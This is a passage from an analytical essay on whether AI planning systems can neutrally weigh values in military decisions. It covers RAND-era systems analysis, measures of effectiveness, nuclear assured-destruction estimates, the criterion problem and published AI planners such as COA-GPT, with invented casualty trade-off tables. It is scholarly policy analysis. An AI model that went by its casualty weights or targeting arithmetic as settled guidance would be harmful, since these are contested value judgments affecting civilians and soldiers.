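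This conflicts with the hope that written values will let subordinates act as their leader would. Which prediction is right depends on how often a unit meets a case that its leaders' stated values do not cover. Armed forces could measure that in exercises by counting how often operators have to add or override a value.

The bread-and-butter argument also assumes that the machine supplies only predictions. A language model asked to pick the best of three plans supplies a judgment as well, which could replace a human one. Human judgment may well matter more as prediction becomes easier to get, but an organization can still use less of it.

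### What has to be true

This view holds only if leaders can say in advance what they want, the system follows what they say, and the options and forecasts add no other value judgments.

Stating aims in advance is hard even in peacetime. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, calls clarifying goals "famously difficult" in politics. A cabinet can often agree on a plan without agreeing on the reasons for it, and a formula would remove that option. In war, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to respond to efficient targeting by presenting more morally fraught targets, so the enemy may have deliberately created the cases to which leaders assigned no value. DeWees and colleagues admit that their scheme fails if leaders will not state their trade-offs. The machine then either cannot help or hides the trade-offs that its value model implies. The second outcome seems more likely,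 because a program with a missing weight still returns a ranking.

A program will follow a written formula, but the formula is still difficult to write. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defense program. Parnas argued that nobody could specify what the software had to do, so he would not know what a proof of its correctness meant. Whether a language model follows stated values has to be tested by experiment. Language models can at least respond to such values. In a medical triage example in *ALIGN* (2025), a model instructed to give moral merit a high priority treated a thief after the person who had tried to stop the thief.

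Defenders of the view examine the remaining condition least. DeWees and colleagues call the first three steps "complicated but unobjectionable", although they do want developers to show that the options and estimates are not biased toward wanton destruction. Their deliberately simplified example shows how values can enter without any such bias. They list the lives of bystanders among the things the pilot must value, but none of the four outcomes mentions bystanders, so the value the pilot places on their lives cannot affect the choice.

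Actual designs have similar gaps. The South Korean paper *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* leaves strategy out of its planning system because strategy involves diplomacy and politics. The system would take its purpose from a higher headquarters' written orders. A language model would extract the assigned tasks and also the implied ones, which the paper defines as tasks that commanders identify by their own judgment. The simulation that compares the plans would learn partly from plans that participants in earlier tactical discussions had selected as optimal, so it could reproduce their priorities even if the orders stated the government's aims perfectly.

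Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, come closer to keeping humans in charge of values. In their design, which the US Defense Department partly funded, a commander approves the ethical measures before a simulation begins and chooses among a few options at the end. In between, there are too many cases for a human to weigh, so the software calculates each measure's weight from how its scores vary. They reason that a measure that hardly varies does little to distinguish the options, so casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. But a commander who saw high casualties in every scenario might conclude that she needed better options.

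They tested three ways of calculating the weights on two simulated scenarios, to see which scenario was more favorable for using an autonomous weapon. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of attacking, and "proportionality" for how ethically acceptable the attack would be.

| Basis for the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
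|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the simulation | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Each measure's variation compared with the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.50** | 9.00 |
| Gap between the simulation and an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |

The ranking reverses in the last row, although the underlying scores are the same in every row. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgment should enter the calculation, and they assume that the commander has already built her priorities into the scale of each measure. But nobody had decided that proportionality mattered 13 times as much as force protection. It received 93% of the weight because the simulation differed more from the expert's estimates on that measure.

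## The view that some political goods should not be scored

DeWees and colleagues want commanders to choose the weights, while Akay and colleagues let software calculate some of them. Both designs assume that everything at stake can be measured on one scale. Other critics argue that legitimacy, honor, trust between allies and the worth of a cause cannot be measured this way, and that a number distorts them no matter who picks it.

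The critics make three separate claims:

- Nobody can measure these goods.
- People can measure them, but cannot compare them with lives or days on a single scale.
- Comparing them by formula wrongs someone, or dulls the judgment of the people who use the formula, even if the numbers are accurate.

Better data could answer a complaint about measurement, but would do nothing for someone who objects to the comparison itself.

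The dispute took shape in the 1960s. Defense secretary Robert McNamara hired economists from RAND, a research institute created by the Air Force, to compare weapons and strategies by their "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963), the armed services had to submit several options with figures for each, and often did not get their first choice. Admiral George Anderson, who had just retired as head of the navy, complained that analysts were now placed above professional officers instead of advising them. The magazine worried that people with little military experience let cost-effectiveness substitute for values they did not know.

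### Measuring legitimacy

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) applies a similar criticism to COA-GPT, an experimental planner at the US Army Research Laboratory. A language model drafts courses of action and a simulation scores them. A plan gains 10 points for eliminating an enemy unit or seizing key terrain, and loses 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats.

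In an invented example, a frontal attack destroys nine enemy units and loses four friendly ones, for a score of 50. An encirclement seizes two crossings, destroys one enemy unit and loses none of its own, for a score of 30. The attack scores higher, although many commanders would prefer to surround the enemy and keep their own force intact. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, compares the measure to the body count in Vietnam. The score also omits legitimacy, the will of the population and the symbolic meaning of a loss.

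It is less clear that political goods such as legitimacy cannot be measured. Pollsters regularly ask people whether they trust their government. Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel, tried to include morale, leadership and luck in a formula for fighting power, though Gallitelli reports that South African mathematicians found discrepancies in it. Failures like this justify putting wide error bars on legitimacy rather than giving it no weight.

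Dupuy wanted to measure morale in order to predict who would win. A government may care about legitimacy for the same reason, because people who reject an occupier may join an insurgency. But it may also think it wrong to rule people who reject it, even if they never resist. A poll can improve the forecast without showing how much that wrong matters. Gallitelli's proposal to replace COA-GPT's fixed scores with confidence estimates and ranges of risk has the same limit. It would show how uncertain the loss of a unit is, but not whether that loss should subtract 10 points from the score.

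The political scientist Philip Green made both complaints in *Deadly Logic* (1966), a critique of nuclear deterrence theory. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, had published a table of possible outcomes of a nuclear war, ranging from 2 million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Green objected that nobody had the evidence to support such calculations. He also argued that the analysts had treated the main moral question, whether a government may rely on threats of mass killing at all, as already settled.

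### A promise and 200 lives

Suppose a cabinet could measure everything about two plans. Under one, it breaks a promise to an ally and 300 people die. Under the other, it keeps the promise and 500 die. After a day of argument, ministers find neither plan better. If they thought the plans exactly equal, reducing the lower toll to 299 would make them choose that plan, but it almost certainly wouldn't. So neither plan is better, and they aren't equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability, meaning that no common scale ranks the two options.

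An ordinary objective function cannot treat two plans as incomparable. If their scores differ, one plan counts as better, and if their scores are equal, saving one more life under either plan makes that plan count as better.

A range of weights can express it, however. Suppose the ministers agree only that keeping the promise is worth somewhere between 100 and 400 lives. Keeping it is the better plan if it is worth more than 200 lives, and the worse plan if it is worth less. When the lower toll falls to 299, the dividing line moves to 201, which is still well inside their range, so they still have no verdict. Software could report exactly that. Incommensurability is therefore a good argument against a single weight and a ranked list, but a weaker one against using numbers at all. (It is also possible that the ministers are just unsure, and would settle on a weight if they had another week.)

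Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, had a different reason for not scoring some goods. In "The Political Economy of Efficiency" (1966), he argued that cost-benefit analysis depends on a political theory, because anyone using it has to assume whose preferences count. He also thought that a society's ability to make decisions together takes priority over any particular decision. A leader who forces through an efficient policy may use up the goodwill needed for the next one.

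An analyst could count lost goodwill against a plan, and Wildavsky himself described several kinds of political cost. But if an alliance's council sets the weights for its planning software, a top-scoring plan that splits the council damages the body that decides what should count toward the score. A penalty for splitting the council could lower that plan's rank, but the council would first have to agree on the penalty.

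### What scoring does to people

Laurence Tribe's "Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?" (1972) contains the broadest version of the objection. Tribe, a law professor, denied that the analysts' techniques were neutral. He argued that the techniques led analysts to concentrate on results and neglect how people reached them, and to turn different kinds of value into quantities of one thing, and that their detached style numbed moral feeling.

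His complaint about results applies to military planning. Two governments could start identical wars with identical casualties, one after a debate and a vote in parliament, and the other because a minister approved the top option on a list. The family of a dead soldier might see a large difference between the two that a table of outcomes would not show.

Scoring a political good can also change it. If an ally learned that a government's promise to it had been scored as equal to 200 lives, the ally would know roughly when to expect betrayal and would probably trust the promise less. This effect is easy to exaggerate, because allies already know that governments sometimes break promises. Still, an ally may reasonably want a partner that would find breaking a promise a hard decision.

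*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* asks whether anything important is lost when algorithms choose targets, and recalls George Orwell's decision not to shoot an enemy soldier during the Spanish Civil War. The shot would have been lawful, but the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. A designer could add a penalty for shooting someone in that state, but only after a person like Orwell had noticed that it mattered.

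Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, fear that officers will lose the ability to notice such things. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School. They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the capacity to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by practice, as they acquire courage by doing brave things. But deferring is also a practice, and an officer who repeatedly accepts a machine's recommendations gets used to doing so, which weakens the officer's judgment. Ringquist and Thompson call this moral deskilling, and think it can happen even when the recommendations are better than the officer's own would have been.

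Generals have always relied on their staffs, but a human staff gets practice by weighing the plans itself. If software weighs them and everyone accepts the result, nobody gets that practice. Pfaff (2026) makes a related point in *Fighting with Data*, arguing that AI-enabled command systems redistribute the thinking between people and machines as well as speeding up existing decisions.

Ringquist and Thompson offer a philosophical argument and do not measure deskilling. They describe Israeli officers in Gaza treating AI output as a recommendation to strike within twenty seconds or less, but explicitly decline to judge how this affected those officers. Armed forces could test the argument by having some staffs plan with ranked lists for a year and others without, then taking the software away and comparing which political problems each group notices in a new case. The result might depend on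 how officers use the software, since a staff that argues every week about the weight given to civilian deaths could end up with better judgment than one that never discusses it.

### Enthoven's reply

Alain Enthoven, who ran systems analysis for McNamara, had an answer to most of these objections. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which he wrote with K. Wayne Smith, defends analysis as a way to bring assumptions into the open, where other people can dispute them. Charles Hitch, Enthoven's superior at the Pentagon, wrote that strategy and cost were "as interdependent as the front and rear sights of a rifle". Decision analysts have since extended Enthoven's point, arguing that any choice between plans implies a trade-off and that refusing to state it only hides it. A cabinet that refuses to score a promise still has to keep it or break it, and people will live or die as a result.

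The best argument for this reply is that hidden trade-offs can be inconsistent, and inconsistency leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a headquarters accepts ten extra deaths among its soldiers in the north to spare ten civilians, but refuses to accept one extra death in the south to spare twenty. Reversing both decisions would save nine soldiers and ten civilians overall, which is better however we weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. Perhaps the headquarters had promised to protect the northern villages, which would be a real reason for the difference. But then someone should say so, and stating the trade-offs prompts people to ask for the reason.

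The reply goes too far when it treats each choice as evidence of a weight. Take the minister with three plans for reopening a strait, and suppose that she picks the armed escort (plan B) over strikes on the mainland (plan A). With the weights used earlier for success and for her own side's deaths, B is 250 points worse. In return, it spares 1,350 civilians and lowers the chance of a wider war by 7 percentage points. If *c* is the number of points charged for a civilian death and *e* the number charged for each percentage point of risk, her choice shows only that

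1,350*c* + 7*e* > 250.

She could have *c* = 0.19 and *e* = 0, which would mean she doesn't care about the risk of a wider war, or *c* = 0 and *e* = 36, which would mean she doesn't care about the civilians. Both could be zero if she chose the escort because she had promised a neutral neighbor not to bomb the mainland.

More choices would narrow the possibilities if her values stayed the same from one case to the next, but they may not. During the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, planes carried more than 1.5 million tons of coal into the city, which would normally make no sense. Air & Space Forces Magazine said that cost was not a factor. An economist could fairly answer that keeping West Berlin must have been worth at least what the airlift cost. But that is a lower bound for one city in one crisis, and a planning system that used it as a weight in the next crisis would be relying on a guess.

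### Limits that hold at any price

Some rules are not supposed to be traded off against other goods. In the strait example, the rule capping civilian deaths excluded plan A and left the government with 250 fewer points. An analyst would be wrong to conclude that the government values the rule at 250 points, because that is only what it gave up by following the rule in this case. Similarly, an official who turns down a $1,000 bribe gives up $1,000 but has not valued honesty at that amount.

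A weight is the wrong tool for a rule such as the ban on killing prisoners. With any finite penalty per prisoner, a large enough military gain would justify the killing. With an infinite penalty, the slightest risk that a prisoner might die would outweigh everything else, including the lives of thousands of other people. The rule concerns what an army may do, so the natural way to program it is as a constraint. Planning software can handle constraints easily, so absolute limits are an argument against weights but not against automated planning as such.

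Few people think such limits have no exceptions. Michael Walzer, who defended the immunity of civilians in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed that it might give way in a "supreme emergency", when a political community faces imminent destruction. He left that judgment to leaders who would have to answer for what they did, whereas a programmer would need to define the emergency in advance.

### Forecasts and criticism without a ranking

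The critics mostly want to change what AI is used for. Gallitelli says doctrine should describe it as a tool for generating, refining and testing courses of action, and never as a decision-maker. A system built on this view could estimate each plan's effects in their own units, list what it had not estimated, and look for flaws in the staff's preferred plan. It would not add up the effects or rank the plans. Officers would then have to recommend a plan in their own words. Ringquist and Thompson would also train officers to plan with and without AI.

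Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, would object even to some of this. They argue that command requires abduction, which means finding the best explanation for a particular and perhaps unprecedented situation, while machine learning relies on induction from past cases. They think more data or computing power would not help. Their argument now seems to overstate the limits of AI. Language models routinely use a single error message to work out why an unfamiliar program failed, which is abduction in the ordinary sense. Their argument is also about reasoning more than values, since a machine could correctly explain an enemy's movements without showing what stopping them was worth.

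The number of options is a harder problem for the critics. Gallitelli notes that a staff can usually evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can generate dozens. A minister will not read dozens of unranked plans, so somebody has to cut them to a few, which requires some ranking. Software could safely drop a plan that another plan beats on every criterion, but only if the criteria include everything that matters, which the critics deny.

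The advice not to score some political goods suits decisions that leaders make a few times in a war, such as whether to extend the war to another country. It is much harder to follow when a headquarters has a thousand targets to work through in a day. If nobody scores those targets, crews will still strike them in some order, perhaps the order in which the software found them.

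## Whether a measure of military success can be neutral

Early in the Second World War, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain put antiaircraft guns and crews on some merchant ships, but the guns were also needed elsewhere, and people argued for nearly a year about whether the program was worthwhile. The results looked poor because the gunners shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks.

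Philip Morse and George Kimball, who did operations research (the scientific study of military operations) for the US Navy, describe a dispute over anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships in *The Use of Measures of Effectiveness*, a chapter of their textbook. The guns shot down the plane in only about 4% of attacks, but analysts eventually realized that this was the wrong figure to look at. The guns were there to protect ships, so the analysts compared ships that had fired on their attackers with ships that had not. Gunfire spoiled the bombers' aim and cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half, which settled the argument in favor of the guns.

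The second measure was easy to agree on because the guns were there to protect ships. The first disagreement among the three views of military planning is over whether larger decisions have a measure like this. If a campaign has a test of success that nobody disputes, a planning system can maximize it without taking any decisions away from political leaders. Otherwise, whoever picks the test makes a political choice before anyone sets a weight.

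### Shared aims and their limits

Wartime analysts often worked on problems where the aim was not in dispute. In the debate over aircraft depth charges, for example, advocates of deep and shallow explosions all wanted to sink submarines and disagreed only about the facts. Crews could not change the depth of the explosion just before an attack, so they had to pick one setting for all attacks. Some squadrons chose 150 feet, although nobody can see a submarine that deep from the air, and an explosion there would only shake one near the surface. The next setting, 50 feet, was a compromise. After a year of argument, a numerical analysis of where submarines were at the moment of attack settled the matter.

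The possible gains were also large, which helped. Morse and Kimball wrote that successful operations research usually improved results by factors of 3 or 10, so they advised analysts to ignore smaller differences at first. If a new patrol pattern finds three times as many submarines for the same flying hours, an admiral will adopt it whether the goal is to save fuel or to sink submarines.

In one patrol area, aircraft made most of their submarine sightings close to shore, but they also spent three-quarters of their hours in the zone nearest the shore. Per hour flown, that zone was only a tenth as productive as the outermost one, which got less than 1% of the flying. Total sightings were therefore a misleading guide to where to fly more. After planning officers moved some flights outward, the submarines there became more wary, though an hour offshore still produced about three times as many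 sightings as an hour inshore. The officers kept some flights inshore for other reasons, so even sightings per hour, though a better measure than total sightings, did not cover everything they wanted from the patrols.

Antitorpedo nets raised a harder question. Merchant ships could swing these nets out on booms. A net stopped about 85% of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20% of their air-propelled ones. U-boats carried the two types in a ratio of about 60 to 40, and a net covered 75% of the ship, so the overall protection was

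(0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.2) × 0.75 = 0.44.

About 600 ships got nets because of such arguments. After U-boats had torpedoed 25 of those ships, analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships with their cargoes. The nets had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes, not counting maintenance, and the analysts recommended fitting no more.

Their reappraisal covered money, time, cargo space, and the labor needed to build and maintain the nets, but it did not list the seamen. If the nets cost twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved, valuing the lives saved at the same amount as the ships and cargoes would have made the nets break even. A government might still have rejected them, perhaps because the same money spent on escorts would have saved more seamen. Morse and Kimball present the case as having a simple yes-or-no answer, but that answer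 depended on what the analysts had counted.

The choice of measure became plainly political when they compared attacks on ships with the bombing of cities. They were wary of adding up the monetary value of the destruction, because a building's price may be very different from its value to a country at war. They suggested counting the man-months the enemy would need to replace what it had lost. They thought that destroying housing was perhaps less important than destroying munitions or factories, unless it made munitions workers less efficient. By this measure, a burned home is either irrelevant or a small success. Someone who thinks that burning homes is a harm would have to count it as a loss instead, and bombing data cannot show which view is right.

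### The criterion problem

Economists at RAND called the general difficulty the criterion problem. Governments would like to choose the policy that does the most for national welfare, but they can't measure that, so they use a criterion instead. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) describes a criterion as a "proximate" indicator, a test that people can apply and hope will lead toward what they really want. McKean illustrates a bad criterion with a motorcycle policeman who judged his progress by how fast he was closing on a speeding car. When the car accelerated away, he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

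McKean also pointed out that efficiency means nothing until someone decides what is useful. Because energy is conserved, all the energy put into a steam engine comes out in some form, so the engine is 100% efficient unless someone decides to count only motion as useful output and exclude waste heat.

He gave three reasons why an optimum on paper always falls short of a real one:

- Analysts compare only a few options. A company choosing between trains and trucks may never consider aircraft.
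- They can allow for only a few of the events outside their control, such as a boom in one region or a decision by their own superiors to move the factory.
- Their criterion is imperfect. Even "maximize profit" is unclear if one policy earns more this year, another earns more in five years, and a third earns more throughout but might cause huge losses.

The third reason matters most here, because companies have a much clearer aim than governments at war. If the aim of profit doesn't determine how much risk a company should take or how long it should wait, the aim of "victory" is unlikely to determine these things for a government. McKean concluded that some partial optimizations may do worse than flipping coins.

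Large organizations also face the problem of sub-optimization, which means making one part of a problem as good as possible by a local test, possibly at the expense of the whole. They have to divide the work, since no minister can compare every use of every truck, but an office that measures itself by letters written per typist may produce many unnecessary letters. How well a local test serves the whole organization also depends on what is being decided. McKean thought that soldiers who bought their clothing from an allowance would look after it much as the Defense Department wished, but that their choices might serve the department rather badly if they had to buy their rifles and grenades from the same allowance.

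In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), Charles Hitch, who led RAND's economists before he went to the Pentagon, considers a navy that judges a convoy's screen of escort ships by its chance of keeping submarines out. The navy could get a perfect result by leaving every ship in harbor. If it ruled that out, the best answer would probably be a very dense screen. Dense screens use many escorts, so the navy could form only a few, and perhaps too little cargo would cross the Atlantic. The navy could add another constraint to deal with this, but Hitch advised analysts to distrust any criterion that needs repeated fixes to avoid absurd results. The escorts existed to increase the flow of war shipping, which the navy's criterion did not measure.

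His warning applies with more force to planning software. Human staff told to maximize the security of the screen would not propose staying in harbor, because they know what convoys are for, but a search program would propose it unless someone had ruled that out. That mistake is easy to spot, but a screen that was slightly too dense would look like a sensible recommendation.

Local tests also fail when the parts of a defense affect one another. *Inadequacy of Cost Per "Kill" as Measure of Effectiveness* uses a simplified mathematical model to show that cost per enemy destroyed, then a common way to compare weapons, can mislead in such cases. The merchant-ship guns would have scored very badly on this measure because they rarely destroyed a plane. Their main effect was to make the planes' bombing less accurate.

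### Bombers and the ratio of gain to cost

Another fault of cost per kill is that it is a ratio, whereas McKean argued that the right test is gains minus costs. Two hypothetical bomber fleets show the difference.

| Fleet (invented) | Cost | Targets destroyed | Targets per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 billion | 10 | 10 |
| Large | $10 billion | 60 | 6 |

The small fleet has the better ratio, but it is no use to a government that must destroy 50 targets to win. Let *v* be the value of destroying one target, in billions of dollars. By gains minus costs, the large fleet is better if

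60*v* − 10 > 10*v* − 1,

which means *v* > 0.18, or $180 million per target. Somebody now has to say whether a target is worth that much. The ratio is tempting because analysts can calculate it without answering this question, but it favors the small fleet even if each target is worth a billion.

Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, traces the criterion problem to RAND's own early efforts to advise the Air Force on intercontinental air war, and names the Strategic Bombing Systems Study, a huge project that Edwin Paxson's team completed in 1950. Hitch and his colleague Andrew Marshall saw logical faults in the criteria such studies used. The bomber study is usually remembered for favoring large numbers of cheap turboprop aircraft over faster jets, and for angering Air Force officers. The officers, many of them pilots, objected that its dollar costs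 left out the lives of the crews.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $10 billion buys either a slow fleet that destroys 70 targets and loses 1,500 airmen, or a fast fleet that destroys 60 and loses 400. The slow fleet is better per dollar, and since the budgets are equal, it is also better by gains minus dollar costs. McKean's correction does not help because it still counts only dollars as costs, while the slow fleet loses 110 more airmen for each extra target it destroys. An analyst could add the expense of training replacements, but that would treat a pilot as expensive equipment. Many of the officers who objected to the study loved fast aircraft and so had an interest in the answer, but their objection was still a good one.

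### How much destruction was enough

McNamara thought nuclear retaliation was better suited to analysis than most military problems. He told Congress that it lent itself to "reasonably precise calculation", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Planners would first find the number, types and locations of the targets, then work out how many weapons of what size would destroy them, and then choose the best way to deliver those weapons. Once planners had a list of targets, the rest was close to arithmetic. But the force was meant to deter a Soviet attack, and planners could not calculate how much destruction that required.

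McNamara's answer was a standard called assured destruction, the damage that American forces could be sure of inflicting even after a Soviet first strike. In 1965 he put it at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. These levels guided how many weapons to buy, while the plans for using them were a separate matter. Enthoven and Smith give the estimates behind the standard in *How Much Is Enough?*

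| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

Doubling the number of warheads from 400 to 800 destroys only one more percentage point of industry, because the additional warheads fall on smaller and smaller cities. This small gain became the basis for arguing that a few hundred delivered warheads were enough. It was a sensible argument against services that wanted ever more missiles, and it gave the Pentagon a reason to stop adding them.

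The same doubling would kill another 22 million people, however, so deaths keep rising after industrial damage has levelled off. The table alone therefore does not give a reason to stop at 400 warheads. Stopping there requires a judgment that the prospect of those additional deaths would add little to deterrence, or would not justify the price of the extra warheads. That judgment may well have been right. But nobody could observe how much damage would deter Soviet leaders, so McNamara had to decide how much to require, and the standard changed. On these estimates, the 1965 levels require roughly 300 to 500 delivered warheads and the 1968 levels roughly 200 to 300.

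### The subjective element and the analysts' reply

James Schlesinger, who worked at RAND and later became defense secretary, thought that technical methods could not eliminate such judgments. In a 1967 paper that Watts quotes, he wrote that measures for the larger problems might improve, but that an "irreducibly subjective element" would remain substantial. In another paper the same year, he argued that such measures must rest on broad strategic criteria, in which political or psychological assessments play a role "whether this be admitted or not".

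More computing power did not remove the need for judgment in choosing a measure of success. RAND's *Measures of Effectiveness and the TALLY* (1973) describes linked models of air and ground war, one of which could track up to 100 airbases and 20 aircraft types on each side. Its summary still concludes that choosing measures of effectiveness "depends on judgment and taste".

Watts claims more generally that no method exists for choosing the right criterion in every case. He admits this may be impossible to prove and supports it with examples. One is the Battle of the Atlantic, which people at the time and since have judged mainly by the tonnage of ships sunk. In November 1942, U-boats sank nearly 730,000 tons of shipping, while Germany lost only 13 submarines. The physicist Patrick Blackett recalled the fear that such losses might make an invasion of Europe impossible in 1943 or even 1944.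 Watts argues that the tonnage figures do little to explain why the Allies eventually won, and that the evidence does not support the common belief that Germany came close to cutting the supply line.

He says that he chose his cases rather than sampling them. They do support his claim, because a few cases that need very different criteria are enough to show that no single criterion works everywhere. But a particular decision can still have one right criterion, as the decision about depth charges seems to have had. Schlesinger claims that even the best available measure for big decisions will contain a political judgment, which is a more damaging claim for automated planning.

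The analysts mostly accepted the point about subjectivity but denied that it counted against analysis. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a RAND book for people who commission and use such studies, explains why measures of effectiveness are inevitably approximate. It still claims that systems analysis, whatever its weaknesses, gives more fruitful and reliable results than any alternative. The best support for this claim is Enthoven's point that other people can dispute an assumption once it is in the open. Anyone who reads the list of costs in the torpedo-net study can see that seamen are missing and ask for a new calculation, which they could not do if the decision rested on an admiral's feeling that nets are a nuisance.

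This reply is persuasive if somebody does read the list, but analysts' own accounts are discouraging. Hitch complained that practitioners often took the first obvious criterion that came to mind and hurried on to the mathematics, although in his experience the choice of criterion affected the results far more than the choice of model. In *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, an experienced analyst recounts mistakes, mostly the analyst's own, that came from badly chosen measures, and concludes that analysts more often spend too little effort on choosing a measure than too much.

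### Who picks the measure

DeWees and colleagues would solve the problem by having commanders state what they value. The founders of the field were wary of this. Hitch called letting the customer choose the criterion "authorititis", and said that no self-respecting scientist would let a customer define the problem in his own field. He was equally scornful of "mechanitis", in which the analyst lists every criterion he can think of, has a machine optimize for each, and then takes something like a majority vote or hands all the confusing results to the customer. McKean agreed that the researcher should usually select the criterion, after the client had described the general aims.

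Hitch had a good reason: a commander who asks for the most secure convoy screen may not realize that the request leads to empty sea lanes, while an analyst who has studied the problem will. But his word "customer" obscures a difference between a minister and a factory owner. An analyst who picks a poor criterion for a factory loses the owner money, but one who decides what counts as success in a war takes that decision from a minister the public can remove, and the public can't remove the analyst. The two concerns are compatible if analysts check each proposed measure for absurd consequences and leaders choose among those that pass.

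McKean suggested something similar for cases where neither the client nor the researcher can settle on one objective. He thought the researcher should then set out the costs and gains of each option, as a consumer magazine does when it compares television sets. The researcher still has to decide which characteristics the buyer cares about.

### What published AI planners score

Recent research designs also use familiar measures of success. COA-GPT, an experimental US Army planner from 2024, was never presented as measuring political success. But its scoring rule rewards destroying attackers and gives no credit for making them ineffective or keeping them away, which repeats the mistake of judging merchant-ship guns by the aircraft they shot down.

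A patrol at Gibraltar shows how much the choice of measure can matter. During the Italian campaign, U-boats were entering the Mediterranean through the strait submerged, so radar could not find them. The Allies set up a barrier patrol of aircraft with magnetic detectors, which could search only a fiftieth to a hundredth as much sea as radar in the same time. According to Morse and Kimball, the patrol led to two sinkings in its first two months and a third contact soon after. No U-boat then tried the passage for more than six months. A rule like COA-GPT's would have given the patrol points for the sinkings, when submarines were still getting through, but none for the months when it had closed the strait.

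The South Korean design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* would use broader criteria, comparing plans by their probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability. Success, however, means different things at different levels of command. Tactical units try to secure key terrain, while higher formations aim at the "core" of the enemy force, such as an army group's command post. A battalion's plan could therefore have an excellent chance of taking a hill without helping the larger operation. The design guards against this sub-optimization mainly through the text of orders from higher command.

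The paper also describes two ways of choosing a plan. In one passage, the system weighs the strengths and weaknesses of each plan together. In another, it selects the plan most likely to succeed and examines strengths and weaknesses afterwards. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plan X has an 81% chance of success with 40% damage, and plan Y has a 79% chance with 10% damage. Under the second method, the system picks X, accepting 30 more percentage points of damage for a chance of success two points higher. Under the first, it might pick Y, depending on weights that the paper does not set. The paper does not name harm to civilians among its criteria, although the system's intelligence stage is supposed to record hospitals and cultural sites.

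The designers insist that the system show commanders how it derived each predicted outcome and in which phase of the operation an advantage appeared. These explanations would be very useful for checking the predictions, but they wouldn't show why likelihood of success should decide which plan to choose.

These systems at least have a stated measure of success. A language model asked to pick a plan may not have one, so nobody can dispute the measure it uses until someone works out what it is.

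### What a neutral measure would have to look like

It helps to ask whether a measure is neutral for a particular choice, rather than in general. Suppose several people are entitled to a say in a decision, and each has a defensible measure of success. A recommendation is neutral among them if the same plan comes out best on every measure, because then it doesn't matter whose measure the software used.

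Some real decisions pass this test. During the war the US submarine force introduced an electric torpedo that was slower than the older steam torpedoes but left no visible wake, which was expected to protect submarines by hiding the direction of the attack. Analysts later estimated that if every American submarine had carried only electric torpedoes in 1944, Japan would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships, and probably not a single American submarine would have been saved. Morse and Kimball report the recommendation to use steam torpedoes against merchant ships. It served an admiral who wanted more sinkings and gave one who cared only about his crews no reason to object.

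The invented plans for reopening a strait do not pass, because "reopened" has several possible meanings. The plans might have these chances of meeting three of them:

| Plan (invented) | Tanker gets through | Insurers return | Agreement signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strikes on the mainland | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| B: armed escort | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| C: blockade and talks | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

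Each plan is best on one measure. A system that maximizes "the probability of reopening the strait" must use one of these measures or some mixture of them, and that choice determines which plan it recommends. More accurate forecasts would not settle the choice, because the ministers could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which plan is best.

A new option can sometimes let people who disagree about the measure agree on a plan. Hitch thought that when analysts could not combine two aims into one measure, they should look for a solution that did nearly as well as possible on both, even if that meant inventing a new formation. If the staff came up with a fourth plan that scored 0.96, 0.70 and 0.45, the ministers could order the same operation while still disagreeing about what "reopened" meant. Software that can generate dozens of plans might be good at finding such options.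 But none of the three scores includes deaths, so the agreement would end once a minister asked how many people the fourth plan would kill.

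## How many deaths a plan accepts

Predicting how many people a plan will kill is different from deciding how many deaths are acceptable, which is a value judgment. Planners can build that judgment into software as a weight, which sets how much each death counts against a plan, or as a constraint, which limits the number of deaths.

### A price or a limit

In the invented strait example, the original formula counted success and the state's own deaths but not civilian deaths, and plan A, the strikes on the mainland, scored best. Either method can change that result.

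| Plan (invented) | Civilian deaths | Wins if each civilian death costs | Wins if the limit on civilian deaths is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strikes on the mainland | 1,500 | less than 0.19 points | 1,500 or more |
| B: armed escort | 150 | 0.19 to 0.75 points | 150 to 1,499 |
| C: blockade and talks | 50 | more than 0.75 points | 50 to 149 |

A limit of 100, for example, selects the blockade and talks.

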